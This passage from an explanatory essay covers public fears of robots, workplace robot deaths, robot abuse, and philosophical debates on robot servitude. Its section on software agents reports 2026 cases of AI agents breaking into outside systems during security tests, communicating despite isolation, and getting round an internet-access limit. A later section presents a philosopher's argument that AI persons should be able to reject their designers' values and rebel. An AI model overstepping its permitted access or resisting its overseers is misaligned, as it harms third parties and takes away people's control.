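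The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also make some people dislike it, which could have hidden a positive effect on others. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a small overall effect. The researchers also describe an experiment by Mara and Appel, in which people who read a short story about a robot thought it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. A story can therefore make a strange machine less disturbing, at least for a while.

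These results can't show how a film about a murderous robot affects viewers, because *Robot and Frank* is about a friendship. Appel and colleagues say that a story in which technology punishes human arrogance might have a more negative effect.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came closer to answering this question in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They varied whether people read about "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots", and whether they answered questions about science fiction films before or after giving their opinion of the weapons. Neither change made a significant difference to opinions in the sample as a whole.

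People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The researchers set the order of the questions, so taste alone can't easily explain its effect. Thinking about the films seems to have strengthened opposition, but only among the keenest fans, and a result confined to one part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance.

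Carpenter and Young also point out that few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. The researchers conclude that Americans are mainly afraid of the weapons themselves. That seems likely, but people don't always know where their fears come from, so films may still have influenced them.

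All these comparisons are also limited because many people who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it. If a century of such stories has given nearly everyone the same idea of a robot, heavy and light viewers will differ little, and one more film won't change much. Scharre's suspicion could then be right even though researchers find only small effects. But one could use the same argument to defend his suspicion against almost any result. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a shared way to think about robots, but that its effect on ordinary audiences is complex and depends heavily on context.

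### News reports and viral videos

Newspapers were already exaggerating the powers of thinking machines when few such machines existed. Press reports about the early computers, quoted in Oxford University Press (2018), predicted that humans would become extinct, "victims of their own brain products", and that any survivors would become "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". When a pilot version of Alan Turing's ACE computer went on public display, the press called it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

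More recent coverage is less one-sided. Obozintsev analysed a small sample of reports about AI from three major American newspapers and a cable news network, and found that most were positive. The two most common themes were social progress and runaway science, which was compared to Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, agrees that much popular coverage of AI is sensational and can mislead people, but argues that the public needs vivid stories to take part in debates about such a technical subject. Coverage limited to error rates and safety standards would be less frightening, but would probably attract fewer readers.

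Many people now see advanced robots mainly in short videos. For *I saw it on YouTube*, Küster and colleagues showed 160 people four popular videos from the robotics company Boston Dynamics and one of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Their results suggest that unexpectedly humanlike abilities may do more than humanlike looks to make people think a robot has a mind, though looks may do more to arouse compassion. Watching the advanced robots also changed participants' attitudes towards future AI, even though viewers can learn little from a company's best clip about what a robot can do reliably.

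Videos of malfunctions can also mislead people. In 2025, a clip of a humanoid robot thrashing about while it hung from a crane spread widely online. The thrashing probably came from the robot's balance control, though it looks like rage or an attempt to escape. A humanoid measures its tilt many times a second and moves its limbs to correct it. If its software is designed to work with its feet on the ground, these corrections won't work while it hangs in the air, and its movements may grow larger and larger.

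On this explanation, the robot can thrash without being angry, but it could still hurt anyone standing beside it. Viewers who think it is trying to escape are probably mistaken, but it makes sense for them to want to keep their distance.

### How robots have killed people at work

In 1979, a robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant. This was the first robot-related death in the United States, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). An arm that retrieved parts struck him and kept working, whereas a person who had hit a colleague by accident would have stopped to help. Nobody found him for 30 minutes.

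Early records of such deaths are patchy. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, published seven years after Williams died, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) called their case the first "publicly documented" one in the United States. The case was apparently a 1984 death in which someone entered a die-casting robot's enclosure without turning off the power, and the arm struck him.

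To find later deaths, Layne searched the US government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each description to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths over 26 years. The circumstances in the table overlap, so one death can appear in several rows.

| Circumstance | Deaths (out of 41) |
|---|---|
| The robot stayed in one place, like a factory arm | 34 |
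| The robot touched or struck the worker while moving under its own power | 32 |
| The death happened in manufacturing | 32 |
| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 |
| The maintenance involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault | 12 |

Murashov, Hearl and Howard (2016) point out in *Working safely with robot workers* that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. Factories therefore often keep people away from them with cages or light beams that detect anyone who enters. Maintenance is dangerous because a worker may have to go inside the barrier. If the power is still on, a robot that has been standing still can suddenly start its next movement.

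Several of the deaths Layne describes happened this way. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed him. In a third case, someone accidentally triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. The usual precaution is to turn off the power and lock the switch, so that nobody can turn the power back on while a colleague is inside.

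Some participants in the autonomy experiments feared robots that could ignore commands. The robots in these accidents had the simpler fault of being unable to detect people. Robots with better sensors and more independence could have saved some of these workers, for example by stopping the arm when a person came within reach.

### How large is the risk?

Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year. Machines of all kinds killed about 770 American workers a year between 1992 and 2010, according to a study reported by LexisNexis (2015). On these figures, robots caused roughly one in every 500 deaths involving machines.

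Layne's count may be too low, since some descriptions lacked detail and others may have used words he did not search for. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier government figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne counted, over a slightly shorter period, perhaps because the two counts define robots differently. But even 61 deaths would be only about one in 300 of the deaths involving machines.

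The comparison shows that robots kill few workers, but it does not show that working beside one is safe. Far more people work with ordinary machines, so comparing the risks would require knowing how many hours people spend near each kind. A technician who clears jams from a robot every day could be in much greater danger than the totals suggest.

The number of robot-related deaths in the United States barely changed over the 26 years, with nine in 1998–2002 and nine in 2013–2017. Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, although the installation figures are not specific to the United States.

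Deaths are only part of the harm. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses American employers' reports of severe injuries. It recommends guards, sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and measures to prevent finger amputations once a robot has made contact. A full account would also include the injuries robots prevent by taking over dangerous work, which lists of accidents omit.

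Deaths could become more common with newer robots. Layne's record ends in 2017, and most of the deaths in it involved traditional industrial robots. He expects more people to work near robots as prices fall and smaller firms buy them. Mobile robots and robots that work alongside people don't stay behind a fence, so their safety depends much more on sensors and software. Dawn Castillo, a government safety researcher, said in 2017 that she and her colleagues suspected deaths would increase for similar reasons.

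### Software agents that went too far

In the accidents that Layne describes, people died because they were in a robot's way. Events in 2026 raised a different concern when some AI systems did things their developers had not authorised. These systems were software agents, programs that carry out a task by choosing one step after another. They had no bodies and were not robots in the usual sense, but they went beyond the limits people had set, as many people fear robots will.

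In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its agents' computer security skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

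METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, whereas the robots in *R.U.R.* organise in secret to prepare a rebellion.

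Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round a limit on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. The company then paused other training and tests in which its most capable models used tools.

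These cases are good evidence that AI systems can act outside their permitted scope, sometimes in large numbers and before their developers understand what is happening. They don't show that the systems hate people or want to be free. An agent trying to get a high score has a reason to get past any barrier in its way, whether or not it feels anything. A wish for freedom would be a more plausible explanation if the agents had abandoned the test to escape.

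The victims suffered a real intrusion even though the developers meant well and the agents showed no obvious ill will. If similar software controlled a robot, it could injure someone by going beyond its instructions, but the 2026 cases can't show how likely that is. A robot has to deal with doors, stairs and a limited battery, and people nearby may be able to cut its power.

### Which fears are reasonable?

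The fear that an existing robot will attack someone out of anger is exaggerated. Most industrial robots can't detect a person, let alone get angry at one. Most people have little reason to fear that a factory robot will kill them, because they never go near one.

A maintenance worker has good reason to fear a robot that might restart. The fear of unreliable machines, the second most common worry among employees in the Finnish study, is also reasonable. The agents' behaviour in 2026 gives people some reason to distrust developers who promise that a system will stay within its limits. Evidence also partly supports the fear of losing a job to a robot, although researchers have measured smaller losses than many forecasts predicted.

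Past accidents can't show whether robots will ever take over, or how safe humanoids will be in homes with children. No robot has led a revolt, but none has been able to. Similarly, nobody had died in an aeroplane crash by 1900, because nobody had built an aeroplane that worked. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely may still want precautions because of how much could be lost, and 41 deaths in factories don't refute that argument. The deaths don't support a prediction of revolt either, and anyone who predicts one has to explain what would lead machines to revolt.

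## Why do people mistreat robots?

Researchers use the term "robot abuse" for hitting, obstructing, insulting or damaging a robot on purpose. Children who did this in a Japanese shopping centre mostly said they were curious or enjoying themselves, while adults who burned driverless cars may have been angry with the police or a company. Fear of robots probably explains only some of this behaviour. Many people feel sorry for a robot when someone mistreats it.

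### Children in a shopping centre

For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Dražen Brščić and three colleagues sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping centre in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, children kept getting in the robot's way, especially in groups without adults, and some went on to punch and kick it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

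The team then wrote a program that estimated the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how many pedestrians were nearby and whether they were taller than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, the robot moved towards taller people or a busier area. This reduced the abuse, but a robot can't do its job while it is moving away from children.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they had wanted to see how it would react or had enjoyed what they did. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% described the robot as humanlike and only 13% as machine-like, and half believed they were causing it stress or pain.

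The interviews don't show that humanlike robots attract more violence, because the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Children who left it alone may have thought it just as humanlike. A five-year-old who says that a robot is in pain may also be half pretending, as children do with dolls.

Other children seem to make the abuse worse. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, divided the behaviour into four stages. They looked for factors associated with each stage in 12 hours of data on 522 children who visited the area and 40 hours of data on 363 children who had physically abused the robot.

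| Stage | More common when |
|---|---|
| Approaching the robot | Other children were there |
| Mild abuse | Another child was doing the same |
| Physical abuse, such as kicking | Another child was doing the same |
| Severe abuse | Another child joined in, or others encouraged it |

These are correlations, and rough children may simply be friends with each other. But a child who kicks a robot while her friends cheer is partly performing for them, so her feelings about robots may not matter much.

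### hitchBOT, delivery robots and driverless cars

hitchBOT was a talking robot about the size of a five-year-old, with pool noodles for arms and legs. It couldn't move by itself, so it relied on strangers to give it lifts. In 2014 it crossed Canada, a journey of more than 10,000 kilometres, in 26 days without any damage, as Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019) recount in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*. It later travelled around Germany and the Netherlands. On 17 July 2015 it set off from Massachusetts for San Francisco, and early on 1 August someone destroyed it in Philadelphia. DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015) reports that its makers received a picture of the remains but could not track them, because the battery had died.

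It is still unknown why vandals attacked hitchBOT. A surveillance video that appeared to show the attack was fake, according to McMaster University's *hitchBOT creators* (2015), and the robot's makers did not want to find the culprits or press charges. Some people blamed Americans in general, as in Refinery29's headline *Cute Hitchhiking Robot’s Trek Cut Short Because Americans Are Awful* (2015). One attack is poor evidence for that, and Americans had been the most positive about interacting with robots in the 2007 survey by Bartneck's team.

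People now treat delivery robots similarly. Ali Kashani, the head of Serve Robotics, told Semafor that his delivery-robot company has to pay for repairs after people kick, ride on or deface its robots. Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) presents this as humans starting to "fight back", but Kashani considers it a natural problem while people learn to share public spaces with robots. In Philadelphia, people have attacked Uber Eats robots. Two Temple University researchers told Billy Penn, a local news site, that such attacks had been happening all over the country long before those robots arrived. The site also found many examples of people filming themselves attacking robots, so adults may want an audience as much as the children in Osaka did.

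The most destructive attacks have been on Waymo's driverless taxis. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* (2024). Mollman (2024) describes a video in which people cheer as someone hits the windows with a skateboard.

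On 8 June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles burned several more Waymo robotaxis during demonstrations against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Gitlin's early report, *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* (2025), listed five vandalised cars, three of them burned. Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) later reported that at least five had burned.

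### Protest, control or a lack of consequences?

Curiosity explains much of what the children did, but protest is a more likely motive for the crowd that burned the Waymos in Los Angeles. Gitlin reports that people summoned the Waymos to the demonstration, which suggests that they chose the cars as targets. 404 Media (2025) reports that someone had painted a slogan against ICE on the cars, and points out that the cars carry video cameras. Police had previously used footage from a Waymo to investigate a hit-and-run, according to *Waymo robotaxis, Lime e-scooters set ablaze during LA protests*. A protester could therefore see the cars as part of police surveillance.

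But protesters also set fire to rental scooters, which do nothing by themselves. According to Fortune (2025), both the cars and the scooters may have been targeted just because of where they were. The motive for the San Francisco attack is even less certain, because it happened at a celebration rather than a protest.

Mistreating robots can also be a protest against lost work. Matt Beane observed semi-autonomous delivery robots in three hospitals, where many of them had replaced people. According to Cosmos, most entry-level workers disliked this, and it seemed to cause resentment. In *Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common*, Beane (2015) connects these workers with the attack on hitchBOT by arguing that robots have become a symbol of inequality and lost jobs. The argument fits the hospitals better, because an employee there might know whose job the robot had taken, whereas hitchBOT had not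 replaced anyone.

People may also feel free to mistreat robots because they see them as outsiders. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, a 2025 study of a robot in a church, describes a group of visitors who kept talking about things unrelated to the building until the robot, which had a female-sounding voice, ended the conversation. One of them then called it "a whore". The researchers suggest that visitors respect the people and objects in a church but may not include a robot among them. However, people use that insult against women, so the visitor may have been repeating an old form of contempt rather than showing a new one towards machines. Perhaps the visitor also wanted to regain control of the exchange after the robot refused to go on talking.

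If people mistreat robots to assert control over something threatening, a more frightening robot should receive more abuse. One experiment found some evidence against this prediction. In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024), 23 children each met four versions of a robot that patrolled a room. One version calmly asked children to move when they blocked its path. The other three became furious, quietly angry or scolding if a child stayed in the way. The furious version spoke louder and faster, waved its arm and said things like "Get out of the way, now!"

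Children obstructed the furious robot 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the calm one. Nine children called the furious robot scary and none called the calm one scary, so fear seems to have discouraged them. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because seven children also called the scolding robot scary, yet children did not obstruct it significantly less often than the calm one. No version significantly changed how long children spent in the robot's way overall, perhaps because a few ignored its anger completely.

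This was a mild test of the control explanation, because the children were safe in a laboratory and an assistant invited reluctant ones to approach the robot. An adult who thinks a robot will take her job might react differently. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite research by Merel Keijsers and others that found power played a role in robot abuse, so a wish for control may matter in some cases.

People probably find it easier to act on all these motives because they face no consequences. In the Osaka shopping centre, the robot gave way to anyone who ignored it, and most abuse happened when no adult was near. One child in the anger experiment said, "Robots do not hit, but a person might." Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify attackers unless the situation is dangerous.

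People need a reason to attack a robot as well as an opportunity. hitchBOT was just as defenceless in Canada, where nobody damaged it. The risk of punishment doesn't stop everyone. Waymo's cars carry cameras, but in July 2024 authorities charged a Bay Area resident with vandalising 17 of the cars in three days.

### Why people feel sorry for robots and still hurt them

Many people react to a damaged robot with sympathy. After the attack on hitchBOT, fans offered to look for its missing parts, build a new robot or give money. Fraser and colleagues analysed 63,632 tweets that mentioned hitchBOT's account, most of them from after the attack. Words associated with anger were 4.7 times as common after the attack as before, those associated with disgust 3.8 times and those associated with sadness 3.6 times.

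The method can't detect irony. Words associated with trust also became slightly more common, partly because people sarcastically welcomed the robot to "the city of brotherly love", Philadelphia's nickname. People who tweeted about hitchBOT were also more likely to care about it than those who had never heard of it. Still, such large increases in anger and sadness are hard to explain if most of these people saw it as just a broken object.

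Owners can become attached to robots that look even less human. Fraser and colleagues mention people who were distressed when their Roomba vacuum cleaners broke down, and Buddhist funerals in Japan for robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal test by the radio programme Radiolab, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a talking toy called a Furby upside down. They held the doll for a long time but quickly let the hamster go. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried about hurting it even though they knew it was a toy.

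Experiments have also asked adults to damage robots. In 2007, Bartneck's team asked participants to interact with a robot and then destroy it with a hammer. The participants described guilt and unease, but all of them apparently did it. In a similar task in 2015, Kate Darling and colleagues found that people hesitated longer if the robot had a name and a personal story. Evidence is mixed on whether people are less likely to harm a robot that seems intelligent. Bartneck and Hu found in 2008 that young adults were less destructive towards such robots, but the scolding robot in the anger experiment, designed to seem intelligent, was no better at stopping children.

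Brain scans also suggest that people empathize with robots, but less than with other people. According to *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people's brains show much the same pattern of response to violence against a robot as to violence against a person, but the response is significantly weaker.

A weak feeling of pity is easy to override. In the hammer experiment, a researcher's request was enough. In the anger experiment, one child said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." Four of the 23 children mentioned feeling sorry, while 13 mentioned curiosity or amusement. A robot that cries out when a child pushes it can make the child feel sorry for it but also curious enough to push it again.

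People can see something as lifelike without thinking it has rights. In 2003, Batya Friedman and colleagues analysed 3,119 online posts about AIBO, a robot dog. Most users described it as having lifelike qualities and mental states, but only 12% expressed the view that it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated.

People can also object to robot abuse without caring about the robot. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude to a rude robot, mainly because it could affect other people or become a habit. Half of all participants also found such rudeness understandable to some extent, for reasons including the robot's lack of feelings.

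### "Clanker"

In the summer of 2025, "clanker" became a popular insult for robots. The word comes from *Star Wars*; Gizmodo (2025) traces it to the 2005 video game *Republic Commando* and says the animated series *The Clone Wars* made it better known from 2008. Know Your Meme reports that a TikTok sketch from 29 June 2025, in which a man shouts at a delivery robot, had 4.8 million views within a week. By August, Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) was calling the term a front-runner for word of the summer. People also began using it for automated call-centre agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

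The linguist Adam Aleksic told The Public's Radio (2025) that the word "clanker" meets a need, because people see more robots in everyday life. Some people had been asking for an insult for AI since January. People may shout it at an automated phone line to complain about a company that no longer has staff answer its phones, or at a passing delivery robot just as a joke for a video.

Other sketches imagine a future in which robots face discrimination in jobs and relationships. Salon (2025) quotes social media users who saw these jokes as thinly disguised racism. One called the meme "an excuse for white people to almost say slurs with plausible deniability". The criticism is strongest when a sketch copies a particular form of racism. A father who forbids his daughter to marry a "clanker", for example, would repeat what opponents of interracial marriage said. Calling a delivery robot a clanker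 for blocking the pavement doesn't copy anything so specific. The American company Westinghouse had mixed robots with racist humour before, in its show robot Rastus.

The word's popularity is weak evidence that people hate or fear robots. A comedian can pretend to be prejudiced against robots because the idea seems absurd, and a viewer may laugh at the robot, the prejudice or both.

### Jokes about revenge

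Robotics companies publish videos in which engineers kick or push walking robots to show that the machines can keep their balance. When a Boston Dynamics employee kicked a robot dog in one such video, some Twitter users expressed discomfort or sadness, according to Fraser and colleagues. Other viewers of such videos joke that the robots will take revenge. Refinery29 made the same joke about hitchBOT, warning its attackers that "The robots will remember this when they make their uprising."

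Empathy is a more plausible source of such jokes than guilt, at least for viewers who say that the kick made them sad. People usually feel guilty about something they have done, and these viewers have only watched. Refinery29's writer addresses the warning to the robot's "vile defilers", and so is accusing someone else. A joke about an uprising doesn't require either feeling, though. Anyone who sees a man kick a robot can predict a rebellion if they know the plot of *R.U.R.* or one of its many successors.

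Researchers could test the guilt explanation by having some people push a robot while others watch, then asking both groups whether robots might one day take revenge. If guilt is responsible, those who pushed the robot should expect revenge more often. The best existing evidence of guilt comes from the hammer experiment, where people broke the robot themselves. They said they felt guilty about it, which is different from fearing that other robots would punish them.

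## Would exploited artificial workers have reason to rebel?

Artificial workers would have a motive to rebel against exploitation only if they minded it, and engineers might be able to build workers that don't. Some philosophers think that building such workers would itself be wrong. But a machine could resist people even if it didn't resent them, because it can't finish a task once someone has switched it off. Treating such a machine kindly would not make it safer, though kindness might have prevented the revolt in *R.U.R.*

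### The argument behind the revolt story

The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), writes that robot fiction almost always combines a fantasy of intelligent servants with guilt that using them would be a new form of slavery. He thinks this guilt often appears as a fear that miserable robots will rise up. The fear depends on an argument with four premises:

1. People want artificial workers for work that people dislike.
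2. The most useful artificial workers need minds much like human minds.
3. Beings with such minds resent subjection.
4. Beings that are both resentful and capable revolt.

A reason to rebel can be a motive or a justification, and a worker can have one without the other. An enslaved man who has come to love his owner would be justified in rebelling, but he might not want to.

People want help with work they dislike. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson cites a study of British villages between 1574 and 1821, in which about 30% of households had servants. Cooking and cleaning for a family could then keep two people busy for 12 hours a day. But people also want artificial workers for jobs that many enjoy. Bryson expected some of the first household robots to tutor children or support infirm people. If anything, this strengthens the argument, because a tutor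 has to understand people better than a floor cleaner does.

Useful workers may not need minds like ours. Washing machines took over most of the work of doing laundry, and they have no minds. Even work that requires intelligence may not require feelings. A robot tutor has to notice when a child is bored, but it can do that without being able to feel bored itself.

An artificial worker might not resent serving, because its designers might give it desires very different from the basic ones that humans have and didn't choose. The World Economic Forum (2018) nevertheless describes a common presumption that artificial minds "will want to be free", which conflicts with people's hopes for "better and better slaves".

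Resentment doesn't always lead to revolt, either. People who hate their jobs often just complain or quit, and oppressed people may not rebel if they expect to lose. But the robots in *R.U.R.* had no legal way to leave, and they outnumbered the humans and had guns and ships.

### Robots that nobody can wrong

Bryson would avoid the problem by building only robots that nobody can wrong. She argues that people decide what a robot wants. It can be frustrated only if someone gives it goals it can't achieve, and even then it will mind only if someone programs it to find failure distressing. A designer could instead make it treat failure as a planning problem.

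Bryson makes a similar argument about abuse. A robot could detect ill-treatment, report it and avoid the abuser without suffering, much as the robot in the Osaka shopping centre moved away from groups of children. On her view, Dr Gall in *R.U.R.* could have given his robots damage sensors instead of pain.

She also thinks builders have a duty to back up each robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a burning building has to hesitate between saving a human and saving a robot. Where possible, they should avoid making robots look human. Owners would then owe a robot nothing beyond the ordinary care they might take of a car or a piano. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she writes that "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

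Bryson's main concern is the harm people do to one another when they treat robots as persons. People might give robots time they would otherwise have spent with friends, and an army or a company might blame its own decisions on a robot. Bryson compares this to an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday, where nobody can apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport if the train doesn't stop.

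Some readers took the title of her chapter to mean that robots could be human and people should still treat them badly. She had explained in the chapter that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and that owning servants is acceptable only if no one dehumanises a person. She later told Eric Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that she regretted the word because its history makes it inseparable from the idea of owning humans.

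Gregory Hampton, who has compared domestic robots with domestic slaves, told Molinsky that defenders of American slavery also claimed that the people they owned weren't human or intelligent. The comparison is unfair to someone who says this about a washing machine because, unlike the slaveholders, she is right. It is more useful as a warning about the future, because owners will still have a reason to deny that their robots have minds even if the evidence changes.

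Hampton also argued that treating a thing like a slave would harm the owner's character even if the thing felt nothing. Bryson fears the opposite mistake, that calling machines human will make people value humans less. Either could be right, but neither cites an experiment comparing the two effects.

Her confidence that builders can avoid creating a being that suffers is easier to challenge. In 2010 she thought it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Few researchers agreed, but *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that it was unclear exactly what LaMDA lacked, and that on some mainstream theories of consciousness, people are already close to creating conscious machines. If so, a company might unintentionally build a robot that can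 suffer, and might never find out.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, describe the dilemma this would create. If people give full rights to robots that feel nothing, they might let five humans die in a fire to save six of those robots. If they deny rights to robots that do feel, they might be keeping slaves. The two philosophers therefore recommend not creating an AI system if it would be unclear whether it deserved the same moral consideration as a human. In practice this is close to Bryson's rule but harder to follow, because builders would have to know which machines could be wronged before building them.

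### A robot that wants to do laundry

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known fictional solution to robot rebellion. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The laws prevent revolt, but a robot could still resent every order it had to obey.

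Obedience can also be dangerous. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), nobody has mistreated the robots, which have instructions to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They follow the last instruction so strictly that they stop people from doing almost anything, and drug those who are unhappy about it.

Petersen would instead remove the resentment. Unlike Bryson, he accepts that people might one day build robots with the same moral standing as humans, and he thinks it might be fine for such robots to do people's housework. He first defended this view in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). Few philosophers had written about the subject by then, and most of them thought such work would be slavery.

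Suppose a company builds a household robot that can think and feel as well as any human. It loves the look and smell of clean, folded laundry as much as most people love a good meal. Nobody threatens it, and it isn't pretending. Petersen argues that the company has done nothing wrong and that people can let the robot do the laundry, since it wants to.

He reaches this conclusion gradually, by imagining a machine that can make a person to any specification. He starts with an ordinary baby, then considers people born with a dislike of tobacco, a love of mathematics or a strong wish to make others happy. Natural selection could in principle produce such people, and nobody would call them less free than anyone else. So he doesn't see why they would be less free if a designer had chosen the same desires. The laundry robot's desire is more specific and more convenient for its owner, but he can't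 find a principled reason to treat it differently.

One objection is that the owner is using the robot as a mere means, which Immanuel Kant considered wrong. Petersen replies that the robot is also pursuing its own goal of doing laundry. If it thought about its life and stopped wanting to do laundry, Petersen argues, forcing it to continue would be wrong. Petersen also argues that if everyone gave up wearing clothes, people would owe the robot dirty laundry to wash.

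Another objection is that a life spent on laundry is unfulfilling. Petersen answers that the robot might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. Even if its life is worse than a sculptor's, it is hard to say who has been harmed, because a robot made to sculpt would have been a different robot. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen allows that it might be better to make the sculptor if the company could make only one of them. But he sees nothing wrong with creating a worthwhile life when a better one is possible, since parents do this all the time.

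A third worry is that owners would start to expect the same service from people who don't enjoy it. He thinks education could prevent this, because people already understand that some of their neighbours like haggis and others don't.

Petersen thinks it would be wrong to create someone who will predictably be miserable or who craves dangerous work. He also admits that he sometimes feels there is something "ethically fishy" about the cases he does defend.

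If Petersen's laundry robot is possible, a mind like ours doesn't have to resent service. But a robot that is content to serve could still revolt later. It is a person who can reflect on its desires, so it might stop wanting to serve. An owner who had come to depend on it might then refuse to let it go, which would give it the same reason for resentment as any other slave.

### Is it wrong to build a happy servant?

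Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree with Petersen, and begin with an extreme case from a Douglas Adams novel. A talking cow that wants to be eaten introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is offended when one of them orders a salad. The cow's mind is as good as the diners', but it thinks its life matters less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its creators, who gave it too little self-respect and left it unable to appreciate its own worth.

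Their robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, is closer to a household servant. He would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, and he agrees with whatever political views his owner holds. If the owner died, Robo-Jeeves would have to change nearly all his desires, but the owner would still have a life of his own without Robo-Jeeves. The two philosophers also doubt that service can be kept separate from sacrifice, because if a shelter had room for only one of them in an emergency, the owner would probably get the place.

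They also think it matters how a robot came to want what it wants. One of their imaginary space probes wakes up already eager to dive into the Sun and die for science. Another grows up, goes to school and thinks about different ways to live before making the same choice. They find the first case hard to judge, but argue that the second probe chooses more freely. If a robot can reflect on its values as humans do, its builders should therefore give it enough time and experience to change them.

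On this view, there is nothing wrong with a robot liking laundry, but the company would wrong it by making it unable to want anything else, or by making it value a clean shirt above its own life. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Cam, a man who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since the 1980s. He enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle at weekends. A self-respecting robot could choose a similar life, but it would leave if the conditions became bad, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

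Schwitzgebel calls an AI system "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match theirs. A system that always met both standards couldn't stand up for itself, so he argues that an artificial person must be able to reject its designers' values and rebel, even violently, if people oppress it badly enough. He would allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as when nothing else could save humanity.

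Schwitzgebel expects classical utilitarians to reject his starting point, because a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. Someone could also object that the laundry robot would rather exist as a servant than not at all. Schwitzgebel answers by imagining parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at age nine. The example shows that creating someone with a life worth living doesn't entitle people to treat them however they like, though the comparison is imperfect because the child would presumably want to go on living, whereas the laundry robot gets what it wants. In an earlier paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe artificial beings more for having created them.

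Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. The problem may remain even if the owner is ideally kind. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) draws on neo-republican philosophy to examine what, if anything, is wrong with a master who never harms his servants. Neo-republicans generally define freedom as not living under someone else's unchecked power. By that definition, a servant isn't free if the master could become cruel whenever he liked.

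These arguments give artificial workers a justification for rebelling, even if the workers have no motive. If Schwitzgebel is right, decent builders would have to give their robots the ability to resent mistreatment, which would make a motive possible. He and Garza acknowledge that such robots would be less useful and more dangerous than obedient ones, and that it might be wise never to build them.

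### Clever servants and dependent masters

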